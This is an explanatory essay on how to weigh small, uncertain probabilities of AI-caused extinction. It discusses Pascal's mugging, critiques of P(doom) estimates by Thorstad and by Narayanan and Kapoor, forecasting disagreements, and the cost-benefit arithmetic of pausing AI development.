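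A probability of one in a billion lies between Borel's limit and Monton's. If only people now alive count, the expected loss is eight deaths, which might justify a cheap precaution but certainly not an expensive one. Counting future people can make far smaller probabilities seem to justify action. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a sequel to the dialogue, the mugger doesn't rely on magic and instead cites research suggesting that ten quadrillion people could still be born. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of securing their existence is then worth ten lives in expectation, so the calculation would justify almost any request for money.

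The source of the one-in-a-billion figure also matters. Astronomers could in principle derive such a figure for an asteroid from observed orbits, and acting on it would be reasonable. Someone who gets it by multiplying guesses about AI can't tell whether the probability is one in a billion or one in a million, so they shouldn't use the figure to dismiss the risk or to justify large sacrifices.

Even when the risk is high, the probability that matters is the chance of making a difference. On Greaves and MacAskill's figure, a $1,000 donation has about a 1 in 100 billion chance of averting catastrophe, even if the risk itself is 2.6 percent. It makes more sense to judge the whole program and then ask whether the donation pays for its share. Judged alone, the donation looks like a Pascal's mugging, but any sensible precaution can look absurd when divided into small enough pieces. A risk of 1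 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5 billion per minute, and a single preflight briefing prevents almost no crashes.

Thorstad also objects to how defenders of dramatic claims about the future often respond when critics say there is little evidence, which is that even a 1 percent chance is enough when the stakes are so high. He replies that 1 percent is a lot for a detailed claim without much support, because countless rival claims contradict it and they can't all have 1 percent. Using this response for several premises also lowers their combined probability, since three independent premises at 1 percent each multiply to one in a million. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answered under the post that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible at the start, and that refusing to give a number amounts to giving the claim no weight. Thorstad's demand for evidence also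 applies to the 5 percent in the example about flawed arguments.

### Should governments use these numbers?

In autumn 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites the post as a sign that such estimates have become mainstream. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should disregard these estimates. They don't object to forecasting in general, but they argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and they see only three possible sources for one.

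No past event resembles extinction by AI, so we can't estimate its probability from past cases. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a minuscule risk, but only for today's technology, not the kind people worry about. We can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but we have no tested theory of how technology and governments will develop. Estimates of AI risk therefore depend on judgment, and judgments differ enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

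Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is just as good but never goes below 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk a thousandfold without being detected. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that these estimates tend to be high because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

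When they republished the essay in 2026, with "(still)" added to its title, they wrote that the estimates had not become more rigorous. Valentine (2026) makes a similar complaint about how experts talk in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*. Most probabilities that the public hears, such as the chance of rain, come from an established procedure. A client whose financial adviser quoted a 0.05 percent risk of ruin would be angry to learn that the figure was a guess, even an honest one.

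One reply is that a government can't avoid judging the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough, disputed probabilities are all anyone has, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a government values each life in the world at $13 million and rejects a $10 billion program that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. It is acting as if that risk were below about one in a million. But it may have rejected the program because it doubted the risk would fall by a tenth, so others can infer only its judgment of the risk and the reduction combined. If it stated both estimates, others could at least see which one to dispute.

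Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable. This argument is a good defense of forecasts about AI progress, which resolve within years, but a weak defense of forecasts of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and worth having even if the risk is negligible. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) gives possible examples. It doubts that AI will cause extinction, but still calls for companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and incidents confidentially, and for clearer liability, more money for testing and better cyber defenses. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent would support all of these measures, though they would hardly think them enough.

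Measures with major drawbacks are different. A commenter on the 2024 essay pointed out that uncertainty also weakens the case against them, because if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The commenter thought a policy should have to be good on balance if the risk is high, as well as if it is low.

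For example, about 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, and a pause would delay it by a year. The pause would then lead to 600,000 more deaths, and to make up for them it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.0075 percentage points. If the risk is 5 percent, the pause has to remove 0.15 percent of it. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the pause has to remove 7.5 percent of it, and if the risk is below about 1 in 13,000, even removing all of it would not be enough. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that restrictions would make AI more dangerous would reject the pause at any of these risk levels.
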